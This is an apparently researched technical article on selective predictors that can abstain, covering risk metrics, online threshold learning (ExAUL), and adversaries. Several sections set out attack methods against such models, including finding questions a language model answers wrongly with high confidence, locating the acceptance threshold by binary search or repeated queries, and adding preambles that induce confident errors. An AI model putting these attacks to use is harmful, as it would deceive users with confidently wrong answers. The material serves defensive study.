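# Adaptive adversaries against selective predictors: exploiting accept and reject decisions, and the limits of black-box attacks

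## Predictors that can decline to answer, and the adversaries they face

A selective predictor either accepts a question and answers it, or rejects the question, in effect replying "I don't know". It might be a system that reads printed characters or a language model that answers trivia questions. Its designers give up some answers so that they can rely more on the rest.

An adversary picks questions to make the predictor fail. It can be a person, a program, or the worst case in a mathematical proof. It can try to make the predictor give a wrong answer or withhold a correct one. An adversary that sees whether the predictor answers or declines can use those decisions to pick later questions. If the predictor also updates during this process, those questions change how it behaves next.

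### The threshold rule and its four outcomes

Selective predictors commonly compute a single confidence score for each answer, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. They accept the answer if the score is at or above a threshold and reject it otherwise.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, apply this rule to language models and use two scores. One is the probability that the model assigned to its answer, adjusted for length. The other is how closely five more sampled answers to the same question agree with the original. Neither score depends on whether the answer is correct, so a model that makes the same mistake every time can score very well.

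Each question ends in one of four ways:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Correct answer given | Accepted error |
| **Rejected** | Wrongful rejection | Error avoided |

Changing the threshold moves a question between the rows of this table, never between the columns. Only a better model does that.

Three quantities summarize a whole run. Let T be the number of questions, A the number of answers given and E the number of accepted errors. Let α be the target risk, meaning the largest share of wrong answers that the operator will tolerate. Then:

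- selective risk = E / A
- risk violation = E − αA
- rejection rate = (T − A) / T

Here is an invented record of ten questions, with the threshold at 0.6 and a target risk of 0.2.

| Question | Score | Answer | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | right | accept | correct answer given |
| 2 | 0.42 | wrong | reject | error avoided |
| 3 | 0.88 | wrong | accept | accepted error |
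| 4 | 0.55 | right | reject | wrongful rejection |
| 5 | 0.74 | right | accept | correct answer given |
| 6 | 0.15 | wrong | reject | error avoided |
| 7 | 0.95 | right | accept | correct answer given |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | accept | accepted error |
| 9 | 0.83 | right | accept | correct answer given |
| 10 | 0.37 | right | reject | wrongful rejection |

The predictor answered six of ten questions and got two wrong, so the selective risk is 2/6, or about 0.33. The target risk of 0.2 allowed 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 errors, so the risk violation is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The predictor rejected the other four questions, so the rejection rate is 0.4.

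A threshold of 0.7 would have removed question 8. The predictor would then have made one error in five answers, giving a selective risk of exactly 0.2, a violation of zero and a rejection rate of 0.5. Removing question 3 as well requires a threshold above its score of 0.88, which also removes the right answers to questions 5 and 9. At 0.9 the predictor makes no errors, but it answers only two questions and withholds four right answers.

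The risk violation equals A × (selective risk − α), where A is the number of answers and α is the target risk. A violation of 50 therefore means a selective risk 0.5 above the target over 100 answers, but only 0.005 above it over 10,000, which an operator might never notice.

A predictor can exploit a loophole in both measures by rejecting everything. Its violation is then zero, and Lee and colleagues set its selective risk to α by convention, so the rejection rate has to be reported alongside both measures. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) closes this loophole by penalizing rejections of clean questions, which come from an ordinary fixed source, but not rejections of injected questions, which the adversary inserts.

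The rejection rate also counts questions 4 and 10, where the predictor's withheld answer was correct, together with questions 2 and 6, where it was right to reject. Telling them apart requires checking the withheld answers, which nobody does in ordinary use.

### The reject option since 1957

Some of the earliest work on rejection concerned machines that read characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) dealt with characters corrupted by bad printing and noise. He assigned a weight to each possible result (error, rejection or correct recognition) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. As an alternative, he minimized the error rate for a given rejection rate.

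The cost version gives a threshold for answering. Suppose an error costs 10, a rejection costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the best guess is right with probability p, answering costs 10(1 − p) on average, while rejecting costs 1. So the predictor should answer when p is at least 0.9. In general, if correct answers cost nothing, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the rejection cost to the error cost. A follow-up, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection, so one can calculate the error rate from the rejection behavior alone.

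All this requires p to be a real probability, and Chow assumed that the character style and noise statistics were known. Later systems often lacked that knowledge. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) compared two ways of rejecting hand-printed characters, one of which was just a threshold on the output of the network's winning unit. Such an output may rank answers usefully without being the probability that they are correct, and then the cost calculation can no longer be used to set the threshold.

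An operator may also prefer not to assign a cost to errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts the cost-based model with one that maximizes coverage, the share of questions accepted, while keeping selective risk under a set limit. Risk violation measures how far a run has exceeded that limit, so it belongs to the second approach.

In the framework of *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), an adversarial environment picks every input. The learner can either answer or say "I don't know", and it sees the correct output each time it declines. Every answer it gives must be accurate, except for a small permitted probability that the whole run fails, and the number of times it says "I don't know" must be bounded.

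Their example is a bar with a group of regular patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether there will be a fight from the list of guests. It keeps every (instigator, peacemaker) pair that fits the evenings so far, and it answers only when all the remaining pairs give the same prediction. After each rejection it learns whether there was a fight, which eliminates at least one pair. With ten patrons there are 90 pairs, so the learner rejects at most 89 times. Memorizing the outcome for each possible guest list separately could take 1,024 rejections.

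This works because the learner's list includes the true rule and the observations contain no noise. Even then, a learner that is banned from making errors may have to reject very many times. For rules of the form "all of these conditions hold" over n yes-or-no variables, a learner that may guess needs at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a learner that may not guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) rejections. For n = 40, that is 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million rejections, so an adversary can make the second learner nearly useless without causing any errors.

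*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) introduced the term "selective classification". It defines a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f produces the label and g(x) is the probability of accepting the input x. Coverage is the average of g over the source of the inputs. Risk is the average loss on accepted inputs, so its formula divides by coverage. Both are averages over a fixed source, whereas the formulas above use counts from one particular record. When an adversary picks each question, there may be no fixed source to average over, so only the counts can be used.

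El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what share of inputs a classifier can accept if it must never be wrong. If the learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, it can reject every input on which the rules that fit the training data disagree. It then makes no errors, and with high probability the share of inputs it rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, this bound on rejections can fail. For linear classifiers, they construct a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject everything. They also point out that their optimal rejection rule doesn't threshold a score, so thresholding is convenient but not optimal, at least in that setting.

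### The repeated game

In the central case the model that produces the answers stays fixed and a learner keeps adjusting the threshold. Lee and colleagues set this up as a game over T rounds, and each round runs as follows:

1. The adversary picks a question together with its correct answer.
2. The predictor produces an answer and a score. The learner draws a threshold at random, according to the weights it currently gives to the possible thresholds, and accepts or rejects.
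3. Feedback arrives and the learner updates its weights.

Suppose the possible thresholds are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. A question with score 0.6 passes the three lowest thresholds, so the learner accepts it with probability 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. The acceptance probability of any question is the total weight on thresholds at or below its score. Over time, the decision record, a list of past questions with the accept or reject decision on each, reveals some information about these weights.

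The kind of feedback in step 3 makes a large difference to the learner. With full feedback, it learns whether each answer was right, including the answers it withheld. With partial feedback, it learns this only for answers it gave, as when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. It then has no way to tell that it wrongly withheld an answer, so it can't correct the mistake.

Some settings reverse the rule. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) consider a battery-powered device that handles easy cases itself and sends hard ones to a large model in the cloud. The device gets a reliable label only when it rejects a case, and its own answers go unchecked, as in the framework of Li and colleagues. Results for one feedback rule don't automatically carry over to the other, and Gangrade and colleagues say it is unclear what their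 results imply for thumbs-up feedback.

The adversary's information is also asymmetric. It picked the correct answer, so it can tell whether any answer the predictor gives is right. But in both of these games, a rejection reveals only that the predictor declined, so the adversary cannot be sure the rejection was wrongful unless it can learn some other way what the predictor would have answered.

### When the adversary chooses, and what it sees

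An attacker's strength depends on when it has to commit to a question and on what it knows at that moment, two separate matters that are easy to confuse.

An oblivious adversary fixes all its questions before the game starts, while an adaptive adversary picks each question after seeing the earlier decisions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an adaptive adversary can use the results of the learner's random draws on earlier steps but not on the current step. An adversary that also knows the current draw is called anticipating, and Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude it.

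How much an adversary gains from being adaptive varies widely. In apple tasting, a learner sees the true label only when it predicts one particular label. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version where the learner chooses the order of the points. Its guarantee against oblivious adversaries is better than its guarantee against adaptive ones by a factor of √(log n), where n is the number of points. For a million points, this factor is about 3.7, ignoring constants.

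The gain is far larger in an example from *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026). A computer keeps one of two memory pages in a cache, and after every miss it evicts a page at random. An adversary that sees which page was evicted can request that page and force a miss in every round. An oblivious adversary, which can't see the evictions, forces a miss in all n rounds with probability only 1/2^n.

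The cache is so vulnerable because the random result persists until the next request. A learner that redraws its threshold every round is less vulnerable, since one round's draw doesn't determine the next. If it drew a threshold once and kept it, an adaptive adversary could estimate the threshold and exploit that estimate for the rest of the game.

Knowledge is a different scale:

| What the adversary sees | What it can work out |
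|---|---|
| Decisions only | Which kinds of question the learner has been accepting lately |
| Decisions and correctness | Which of the accepted answers were errors |
| Scores as well | Which wrong answers look confident, and which right ones look doubtful |
| The algorithm | How the learner will change its weights after a given result |
| Everything except the current draw | The exact acceptance probability of any question it might ask |

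A black-box adversary sits in the top two rows. It sees outcomes but has no access to the algorithm, the scores or the threshold.

An adversary can know a lot about a predictor without being able to adapt to its responses, and vice versa. In the game that El-Yaniv and Wiener define, the adversary knows the learning algorithm completely but moves only once, when it picks the source of the inputs and the true rule. Someone probing a deployed chatbot can react to every reply but knows almost nothing about the system that produces it.

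*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* points out that the difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries disappears when the algorithm is deterministic, because the adversary already knows what the algorithm will do on any input. This is true for an adversary that knows the algorithm. A black-box adversary doesn't, and can only find out what the algorithm will do by watching its decisions.

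How much an adversary knows also matters when interpreting evidence. A theorem that holds against every adaptive adversary covers one that knows the algorithm, since that adversary's strategy is among those the theorem allows. An experiment tests one strategy, so if a black-box adversary fails to break a learner, a better-informed one might still succeed.

### Why the learner needs a random draw

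Suppose a predictor gets question A wrong with a score of 0.7 and question B right with a score of 0.5. No threshold accepts B and rejects A, because A has the higher score. If each accepted error and each wrongful rejection counts as one loss, a threshold of 0.4 accepts both questions and incurs one loss on A, while a threshold of 0.8 rejects both and incurs one loss on B. A threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.7 incurs a loss on both, so the learner has no reason to use it.

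Suppose the learner is deterministic and the adversary knows its algorithm. Before each round, the adversary runs a copy of the algorithm to find the next threshold. If the threshold will be 0.4, it asks A, and if it will be 0.8, it asks B. The learner fails in every round, however it switches between the two thresholds. The adversary could even write out the whole list of questions before the game starts. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) makes the same argument for ordinary prediction, where an adversary that knows a deterministic rule picks the opposite of the predicted label each time.

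The standard measure of this damage is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed threshold on the same questions. For example, if the adversary asks A 60 times and B 40 times over 100 rounds, the learner loses 100 and a fixed threshold of 0.8 loses 40, so the regret is 60. The regret in this game is always at least half the number of rounds, because one of the two questions comes up at most half the time. Regret compares losses on the questions the adversary asked, even though an adaptive adversary would have asked different ones if the learner had decided differently.

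Now suppose the learner flips a fair coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.8 after the adversary has committed to its question. The learner loses each round with probability one half whether the adversary asks A or B, so its expected loss over 100 rounds is 50. Knowing the algorithm, including the odds of the coin, doesn't help the adversary unless those odds are uneven. If the learner picks 0.4 nine times in ten, the adversary can ask A every time and win 90% of the rounds.

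A learner that flips a fair coin would still lose about 50 rounds in 100 to an adversary that asks A every time, while a fixed threshold of 0.8 would lose none. So the learner also has to shift its odds as losses come in. Hedge, a classic method, does this by lowering the weight of each option according to the losses it would have had. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds against both oblivious and adaptive adversaries. ExAUL, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, adapts the same idea to thresholds and partial feedback. Neither randomizing nor shifting the odds helps against an anticipating adversary, which still wins all 100 rounds because it sees how the coin has landed before it picks the question.

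## How an adversary finds questions that are answered wrongly

An adversary that wants accepted errors needs questions that the predictor answers wrongly with a score above the threshold. Question 3 in the invented record, which was answered wrongly with a score of 0.88, is the kind most useful to the adversary, because a threshold high enough to reject that answer also rejects right answers.

The adversary can get more questions like question 3 by searching for ones that the predictor already answers wrongly with high confidence. It can also tamper with an input until the predictor gives a wrong answer a high score.

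### Errors that no threshold can remove

Lee and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is confidently wrong. They asked it questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with reference answers, and scored each answer by its agreement with five more sampled answers. 44.5% of the answers got the highest possible score, and 14.8% of those were wrong, so about 6.6% of all questions got a wrong answer with the top score.

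These errors have the same score as the right answers to another 38% of the questions, so none of the learner's 1,000 thresholds can separate them. Any threshold below 1 accepts the whole group, and a threshold of 1 rejects everything because the scores always stay just under 1.

The score does carry some information. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 28.2% of the questions overall, which implies an error rate of about 39% among answers below the top score. Rejecting all of those would cut the selective risk from 28.2% to 14.8%, but the score can't be used to lower it further. An operator with a target risk of 10% would have to reject nearly everything, and the learner drifts towards doing so when Lee and colleagues set such a target.

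An adversary can ask these questions more often than they naturally occur. If the 6.6% holds across the roughly 79,000 questions in the dataset, about 5,200 are of this kind. If an adversary had the list and asked only those questions, every accepted answer would be wrong, until the learner more or less stopped answering.

The exact figure is uncertain because a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on about 92% of some 4,300 answers to Natural Questions, so some of the 14.8% could be right answers that it marked wrong. The learner gets its feedback from the same grader, though, so it would treat those answers as errors anyway.

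Taking more samples would break some of the ties, but how many depends on how consistently the model repeats its errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9 each time, five samples all agree on it with probability 0.59, and twenty with probability 0.12. If the model repeats the mistake with probability 0.999, twenty samples still all agree with probability 0.98.

### How stubborn confident errors are

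At least in smaller models, many confident errors recur when the same question is asked again. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base language models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The base models were wrong with a confidence of at least 0.95 on 0.2% to 0.5% of the questions, and the instruction-tuned models on 2.5% to 9.3%. When the researchers resampled each of the tuned models' confident errors ten times, the models kept giving the same false answer in 68.4% of cases.

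The raw counts overstate the change a little, since the tuned models also give more right answers with that much confidence. Selective risk at a threshold of 0.95 is a fairer comparison. Calculated from the published counts, it is 2.6% to 3.9% for the base models and 10.5% to 25.6% for the tuned models, which are the ones people talk to.

Huang and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. They report that its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned models, close to the 0.5 that random ranking would give. GPT-5.4's consistency score does better than that on Natural Questions, given the gap between 14.8% and 39%, so the result for small models may not fully apply to it.

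Reasoning before answering makes errors rarer but also more consistent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched rose from 0.59 to 0.77 with reasoning on. The chance rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks, and in all nine that remained when Althoubi kept only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the model was right less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. An adversary facing a reasoning model therefore has fewer failures to find, but a consistency score is less likely to catch each one.

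In the same experiments, a high probability on the 8-billion-parameter model's answer indicated a correct answer when reasoning was off and an error when it was on. With reasoning on, a threshold on that probability would therefore tend to accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

Larger models don't clearly avoid this problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats across many samples stay as common, or become more common, as models grow. All four detection methods it tested performed poorly on these errors. Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where its samples agreed more than 80% of the time. That figure may be unreliable because the data came from runs that students submitted without logging the model version.

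An adversary can also create confident errors by changing how it asks a question. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) started from questions that a model reliably answered correctly and added a short preamble to them. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are taking a test that rewards guessing. Some of the answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these new errors had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

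The confident errors also overlapped between the two preambles. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, about 36% of the questions that failed confidently under either preamble did so under both, compared with only 8% for random sets of errors of the same size. An adversary can therefore reuse questions that fail under one wording as good candidates under another.

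The models in this experiment had at most 27 billion parameters, and the Alice and Bob preamble openly encourages guessing, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But an adversary can write a preamble like that, because it chooses the whole text of the question.

An adversary that can't see any scores could also start with questions about moderately obscure subjects and keep the ones that are answered wrongly. In Huang and colleagues' data, confident errors were most frequent for people, places and things whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

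Existing fixes only partly work. Huang and colleagues tried five defenses that leave the model's weights alone, such as asking it to check its own answer. These removed at most about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. Changing the training objective removed up to 35%. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection by adding a second model, which makes sense because a different model is less likely to be sure of the same mistake.

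### Locating a fixed threshold

An adversary with a stock of wrongly answered questions still has to find out which of them the predictor will accept. Suppose it can rank its questions by score, perhaps because it runs a copy of the same model, and suppose the threshold stays fixed at 0.6. It can then search by halving, where each decision removes half of the remaining range:

| Score of the question asked | Decision | Where the threshold must be |
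|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | reject | above 0.5, at most 1 |
| 0.75 | accept | above 0.5, at most 0.75 |
| 0.625 | accept | above 0.5, at most 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | reject | above 0.5625, at most 0.625 |

Four decisions narrow the threshold to a range of width 1/16, and k decisions narrow it to a range of width 2^−k. Ten decisions are enough to pick out one threshold from a grid of 1,000, because 2^10 is 1,024. If the adversary can rank its questions by score but doesn't know the scores, the same method finds the place in the list where rejections turn into acceptances.

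The search takes so few queries because a single number determines the outcome for every question. Finding the boundary of an image classifier takes far more because it depends on thousands of pixel values.

An adversary that wants only accepted errors could skip searching for the threshold and ask the wrongly answered question with the highest score. By searching, it learns how far down the list it can go, which matters if it has only a few questions near the top. It also finds correctly answered questions just below the threshold, which it can use to cause wrongful rejections.

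### Ranking questions by repetition

Halving fails when the learner draws a new threshold each round. A rejection at 0.5 might only mean that the learner drew a high threshold that round, in which case the adversary would discard the wrong half of the range. A black-box adversary may also have no ranking.

Repeating a question solves both problems, as long as the learner's weights don't change. If the adversary asks the same question n times, the share of acceptances estimates the question's acceptance probability p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, so it is at most 0.05 when n = 100.

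In the earlier example, the thresholds 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Questions with scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 are therefore accepted with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. If the adversary asks each question a hundred times, it will get about 30, 60 and 90 acceptances, give or take 5, so it can rank the questions by score without seeing the scores. If the predictor gets the last question wrong, the adversary also knows that asking it causes an accepted error about nine times in ten.

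The adversary needs many repeats to detect small differences between questions. For two questions with 100 repeats each, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 0.07, so the adversary learns almost nothing from counts of 55 and 50. Reducing the standard error for one question to 0.01 takes up to 2,500 repeats. The adversary can't distinguish scores of 0.6 and 0.7 here with any number of repeats, because no threshold lies between them. It doesn't need to, since the learner treats questions with those scores identically.

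If the learner updates between repeats, the adversary cannot reliably measure a question's acceptance probability by repeating it, because the repeats change that probability. When the learner accepts a wrong answer, it lowers the weight of every threshold that would have accepted that answer, so it is less likely to accept the answer next time.

The size of this effect follows from the update rule of Lee and colleagues. Take a game of 15,000 rounds with 1,000 thresholds and a target risk of 0.2. On the learner's internal scale, an accepted error then costs 0.99, a rejection 0.21 and a correct answer nothing. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each loss changes the weights, is √(ln 1,000 / 15,000), or about 0.021. Leaving out a small correction term, each repeat of a wrongly answered question changes the logarithm of the odds of acceptance, p/(1 − p), by this much on average:

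−0.0215 × (0.99 − 0.21) ≈ −0.017

At the start, all thresholds have equal weight, so a question with a score of 0.6 is accepted with probability 0.6. After the adversary has asked it 100 times, that probability has fallen to roughly 0.22. The adversary counts about 40 acceptances instead of 60, an error of four times the standard error it was relying on. If it then asks another wrongly answered question with the same score 100 times, it counts only about 12 acceptances and would conclude that the two questions have very different scores.

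For questions that the predictor gets right, the acceptance probability moves the other way and more slowly. It rises from the same starting point of 0.6 to about 0.7 over 100 repeats.

The adversary can partly correct for this by alternating its questions instead of finishing one before starting the next. Whatever the weights are, a question with a higher score is never less likely to be accepted than one with a lower score, because every threshold that accepts the lower score also accepts the higher one. Alternating exposes both questions to nearly the same weights, so the order of the counts is still evidence of which question has the higher score, even though the counts don't estimate any fixed probability. But the gap between the two probabilities shrinks as both fall towards zero, and the ranking may come too late to use. Ranking 50 questions with 100 repeats each takes 5,000 rounds,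 a third of the game.

A learner tuned for a longer game also updates more slowly, which makes its acceptance probability easier to measure. With 1.5 million rounds, the learning rate is a tenth as large, and repeating a question 100 times lowers the acceptance probability only from 0.6 to about 0.56.

An operator could also store the decision on each question and return it whenever the question is repeated, so that exact repetition gives the adversary no new information. The adversary would then have to rephrase the question, which can change both the answer and its score.

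### Raising the score of a wrong answer

Galil and El-Yaniv described attacks in 2021 that raise a classifier's confidence in wrong image classifications. Such an attack doesn't have to change the predicted label. Suppose a classifier mistakes a truck for a car with a score of 0.5, and the threshold for accepting a prediction is 0.7. If the adversary alters the pixels until the score passes 0.7, the wrong prediction is accepted instead of rejected. A test that counts correct labels wouldn't detect the attack, because the label was already wrong.

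The usual defense against altered images is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on images that an attack has modified to fool it. This training aims to get the label right and can make the score worse. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many such methods and found that several improve accuracy under attack but worsen the ranking of right and wrong answers.

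Ranking selective predictors by their accuracy under attack can favor the one that accepts more wrong answers. In an invented example, two classifiers each label 100 attacked images and accept the 50 answers with the highest scores. The first labels only 50 images correctly, but its 50 errors have the lowest scores, so it accepts none of them. The second labels 60 correctly, but its errors are spread evenly over the scores, so 20 of its 50 accepted answers are wrong.

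Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence, which is zero or more. Adding one to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the class probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 9, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12, or about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. Evidence of 1, 0 and 0 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The predictor rejects an image when its probabilities are too evenly spread, as measured by their entropy, so it might accept the first example and reject the second.

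During training, for each clean image, an attack looks for a small change to the pixels that shifts the evidence as far as possible, whether or not the predicted label changes. The network's loss combines a term for fitting the labels of the clean images with a penalty for that shift. The attack therefore targets the confidence itself, as an adversary facing a threshold would.

Limiting the shift provably limits the damage. If each class's evidence plus one changes by at most a factor of e^ρ, each class probability changes by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 could rise to at most about 0.61. However, the proof doesn't establish that training keeps ρ small on new images. Support for that comes from experiments, where the method gave a better combination of accuracy and ranking than earlier adversarial training. One of the main comparisons used CIFAR-10, a standard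 set of small images, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that try to change the label. Doing well there is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that target the score without changing the label.

### When rejection defeats a tampering adversary

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that rejecting inputs helps against one kind of tampering. The network turns each input into a list of n numbers, which is a point in n-dimensional space. The adversary can move this point as far as it likes, but only along randomly chosen directions. This is meant to capture how a tiny change to an image can cause a huge change inside a network. The adversary knows the network, the input, the true label and the available directions.

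An adversary can defeat a classifier that cannot reject inputs, because the classifier must label every point in the space, including the vast empty regions far from any data. In a very large ball around the data, at least one class covers no more than half of the volume. An adversary that starts from an example of that class and moves far enough in a random direction therefore reaches a different label with a probability of nearly one half or more. Changing the decision boundary to protect that class exposes another class to the same attack.

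A classifier that can reject doesn't need to label regions without training examples. Balcan and colleagues analyze one that finds the nearest training example and gives its label if the distance is less than a threshold τ, and rejects otherwise. To cause an accepted error, the adversary has to move an input to within τ of a training example from another class, and a random direction is unlikely to lead there.

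Let r be the distance from the original point to the nearest training example of another class, and let m be the number of training examples. If the adversary can move along a single random line, its chance of success is at most about

m × (cτ / r)^(n − 1)

where c is a constant. The classes must therefore be far apart compared with τ, and the space must have many dimensions. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and cτ/r is one half. In 11 dimensions the formula gives 49, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. In 21 dimensions it gives 0.05, and in 31 dimensions about 0.00005.

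The protection weakens as the adversary can move in more directions. If it can move freely within k random dimensions, the exponent drops to n − k, and τ has to be small compared with r√(1 − k/n) instead of r. An adversary that can move in all n dimensions can place the point on top of a training example from another class, and the classifier will accept it with high confidence. Lowering τ helps against weaker adversaries but also makes the classifier reject more ordinary inputs.

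The condition also explains why rejection does so little against errors like those GPT-5.4 makes with a top score. The proof covers inputs that start far from the wrong class and that the adversary has to push across empty space. If an input already lies within τ of a training example from the wrong class, and no example of its own class is closer, the classifier gives the wrong answer without any tampering, so the adversary only has to find that input and submit it.

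## What a learner can guarantee about accepted errors

No learner can rule out accepted errors when an adversary picks the questions, because the learner's first answer, given before any feedback, may be wrong. The learner can still limit how far the errors exceed the number allowed. For ExAUL, Lee and colleagues prove that the risk violation grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the violation per round shrinks towards zero. The bound holds against every adaptive adversary, whatever the quality of the confidence score.

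### The loss

ExAUL chooses its threshold from K evenly spaced values between 0, which accepts everything, and 1, which rejects everything. Lee and colleagues use K = 1,000.

The loss of a threshold in a given round combines a charge for rejecting, a, with a charge for risk, d:

loss = (a + λd) / (1 + λ)

The number λ sets how heavily risk counts. Lee and colleagues set it to √T, where T is the number of rounds. For 15,000 rounds and a target risk α of 0.2, λ is about 122 and the losses are:

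| Result | Rejection charge a | Risk charge d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer given | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted error | 0 | 1 | 0.992 |
| Rejection | 1 | α = 0.2 | 0.206 |

A rejection has a risk loss of α because the losses are shifted to avoid negative values. The risk violation rises by 1 − α with each accepted error, falls by α with each accepted correct answer, and doesn't change with a rejection. Adding α to all three gives losses of 1, 0 and α, and doesn't affect any comparison between thresholds.

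Chow used losses of this kind. Accepting has a lower expected loss than rejecting when the chance of an error is below 0.206/0.992, which equals α + 1/λ, or about 0.208. This test applies separately to each group of questions that a new threshold would add to those accepted. ExAUL would therefore learn to reject a group with a 25% error rate, even if its other accepted answers were accurate enough to keep the overall selective risk under 20%.

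### One piece of feedback, many thresholds

After each round, ExAUL multiplies the weight of each threshold by e^(−η × estimated loss), where η is the learning rate. The loss is difficult to estimate for thresholds that ExAUL didn't draw.

Suppose a question has a score of 0.6 and the learner draws a threshold of 0.25. The learner accepts, and the user reports that the answer was wrong. Any threshold up to 0.6 would have led to the same wrong answer, so the learner knows the loss for all of them. If it draws 0.75 instead, it rejects, as it would with any threshold above 0.6. It then knows the loss for all of those thresholds, because a rejection has the same loss whether the withheld answer was right or wrong. Lee and colleagues call this "feedback unlocking".

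The learner updates only the side of the score that it drew, so it divides the loss by that side's probability to correct for the rounds in which it drew the other side. If the accepting side has a probability of 0.6 and a loss of 0.99, the learner records 1.65 in 60% of rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.99.

Dividing by a very small probability would make the estimates erratic. If the learner accepts a question with probability 0.001, a single error would count as a loss of about 990 and nearly erase the weights of all the thresholds involved. ExAUL therefore adds a small constant γ, equal to η/2, to the probability before dividing. In the 15,000-round game, γ is about 0.011, and the same error counts as a loss of about 85. This makes the estimates slightly too low on average but much steadier.

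This example shows one update with the five thresholds used earlier (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), whose weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. It uses η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 to make the change visible.

- If the learner accepts and the answer is wrong, the estimated loss is 0.99/(0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.53. The weights of the three lowest thresholds shrink by 14%, and the probability of accepting this question next time falls from 0.60 to 0.56.
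- If the learner rejects, the estimated loss is 0.206/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.46. The weights of the two highest thresholds shrink by 4%, and the acceptance probability rises to 0.61.

A rejection thus makes the learner a little more willing to accept, whether or not the withheld answer was right.

After accepting a question, ExAUL could also compute the exact loss of the thresholds that would have rejected it, since that loss is fixed, but its update leaves those thresholds' weights unchanged.

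### Why a thousand thresholds cost little more than two

ExAUL extends Exp3-IX, which Neu (2015) analyzed for bandit problems in *Explore no more*. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only that option's loss. Earlier algorithms with strong guarantees had to occasionally try options at random, even clearly bad ones. Neu showed that adding γ to the probabilities makes this unnecessary.

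Exp3-IX can also choose thresholds, but it treats them as unrelated options and learns only about the one it drew. The main term of Neu's regret bound for Exp3-IX is 2√(2KT ln K), compared with 4√(T ln K) for ExAUL. The extra factor of √K comes from noise in the estimated losses.

Both proofs measure this noise by squaring each threshold's estimated loss, weighting it by the threshold's probability p, and summing over thresholds. Under Exp3-IX, the learner sees a threshold's loss with probability p, and the estimate is then at most 1/p. Each threshold therefore contributes at most p × p × (1/p)² = 1 on average, and K thresholds contribute at most K. Under ExAUL, the learner sees a threshold's loss whenever it picks any threshold on the same side of the score. If P is the total probability of the thresholds on that side, the estimate is at most 1/P, and each threshold contributes at most p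 × P × (1/P)² = p/P on average. These contributions add up to at most 1 on each side, so the total is at most 2 however fine the grid is.

The learning rate has to balance this noise against the time needed to find a good threshold. Apart from smaller terms that depend on the confidence level, ExAUL's regret is at most

2ηT + (2 ln K)/η

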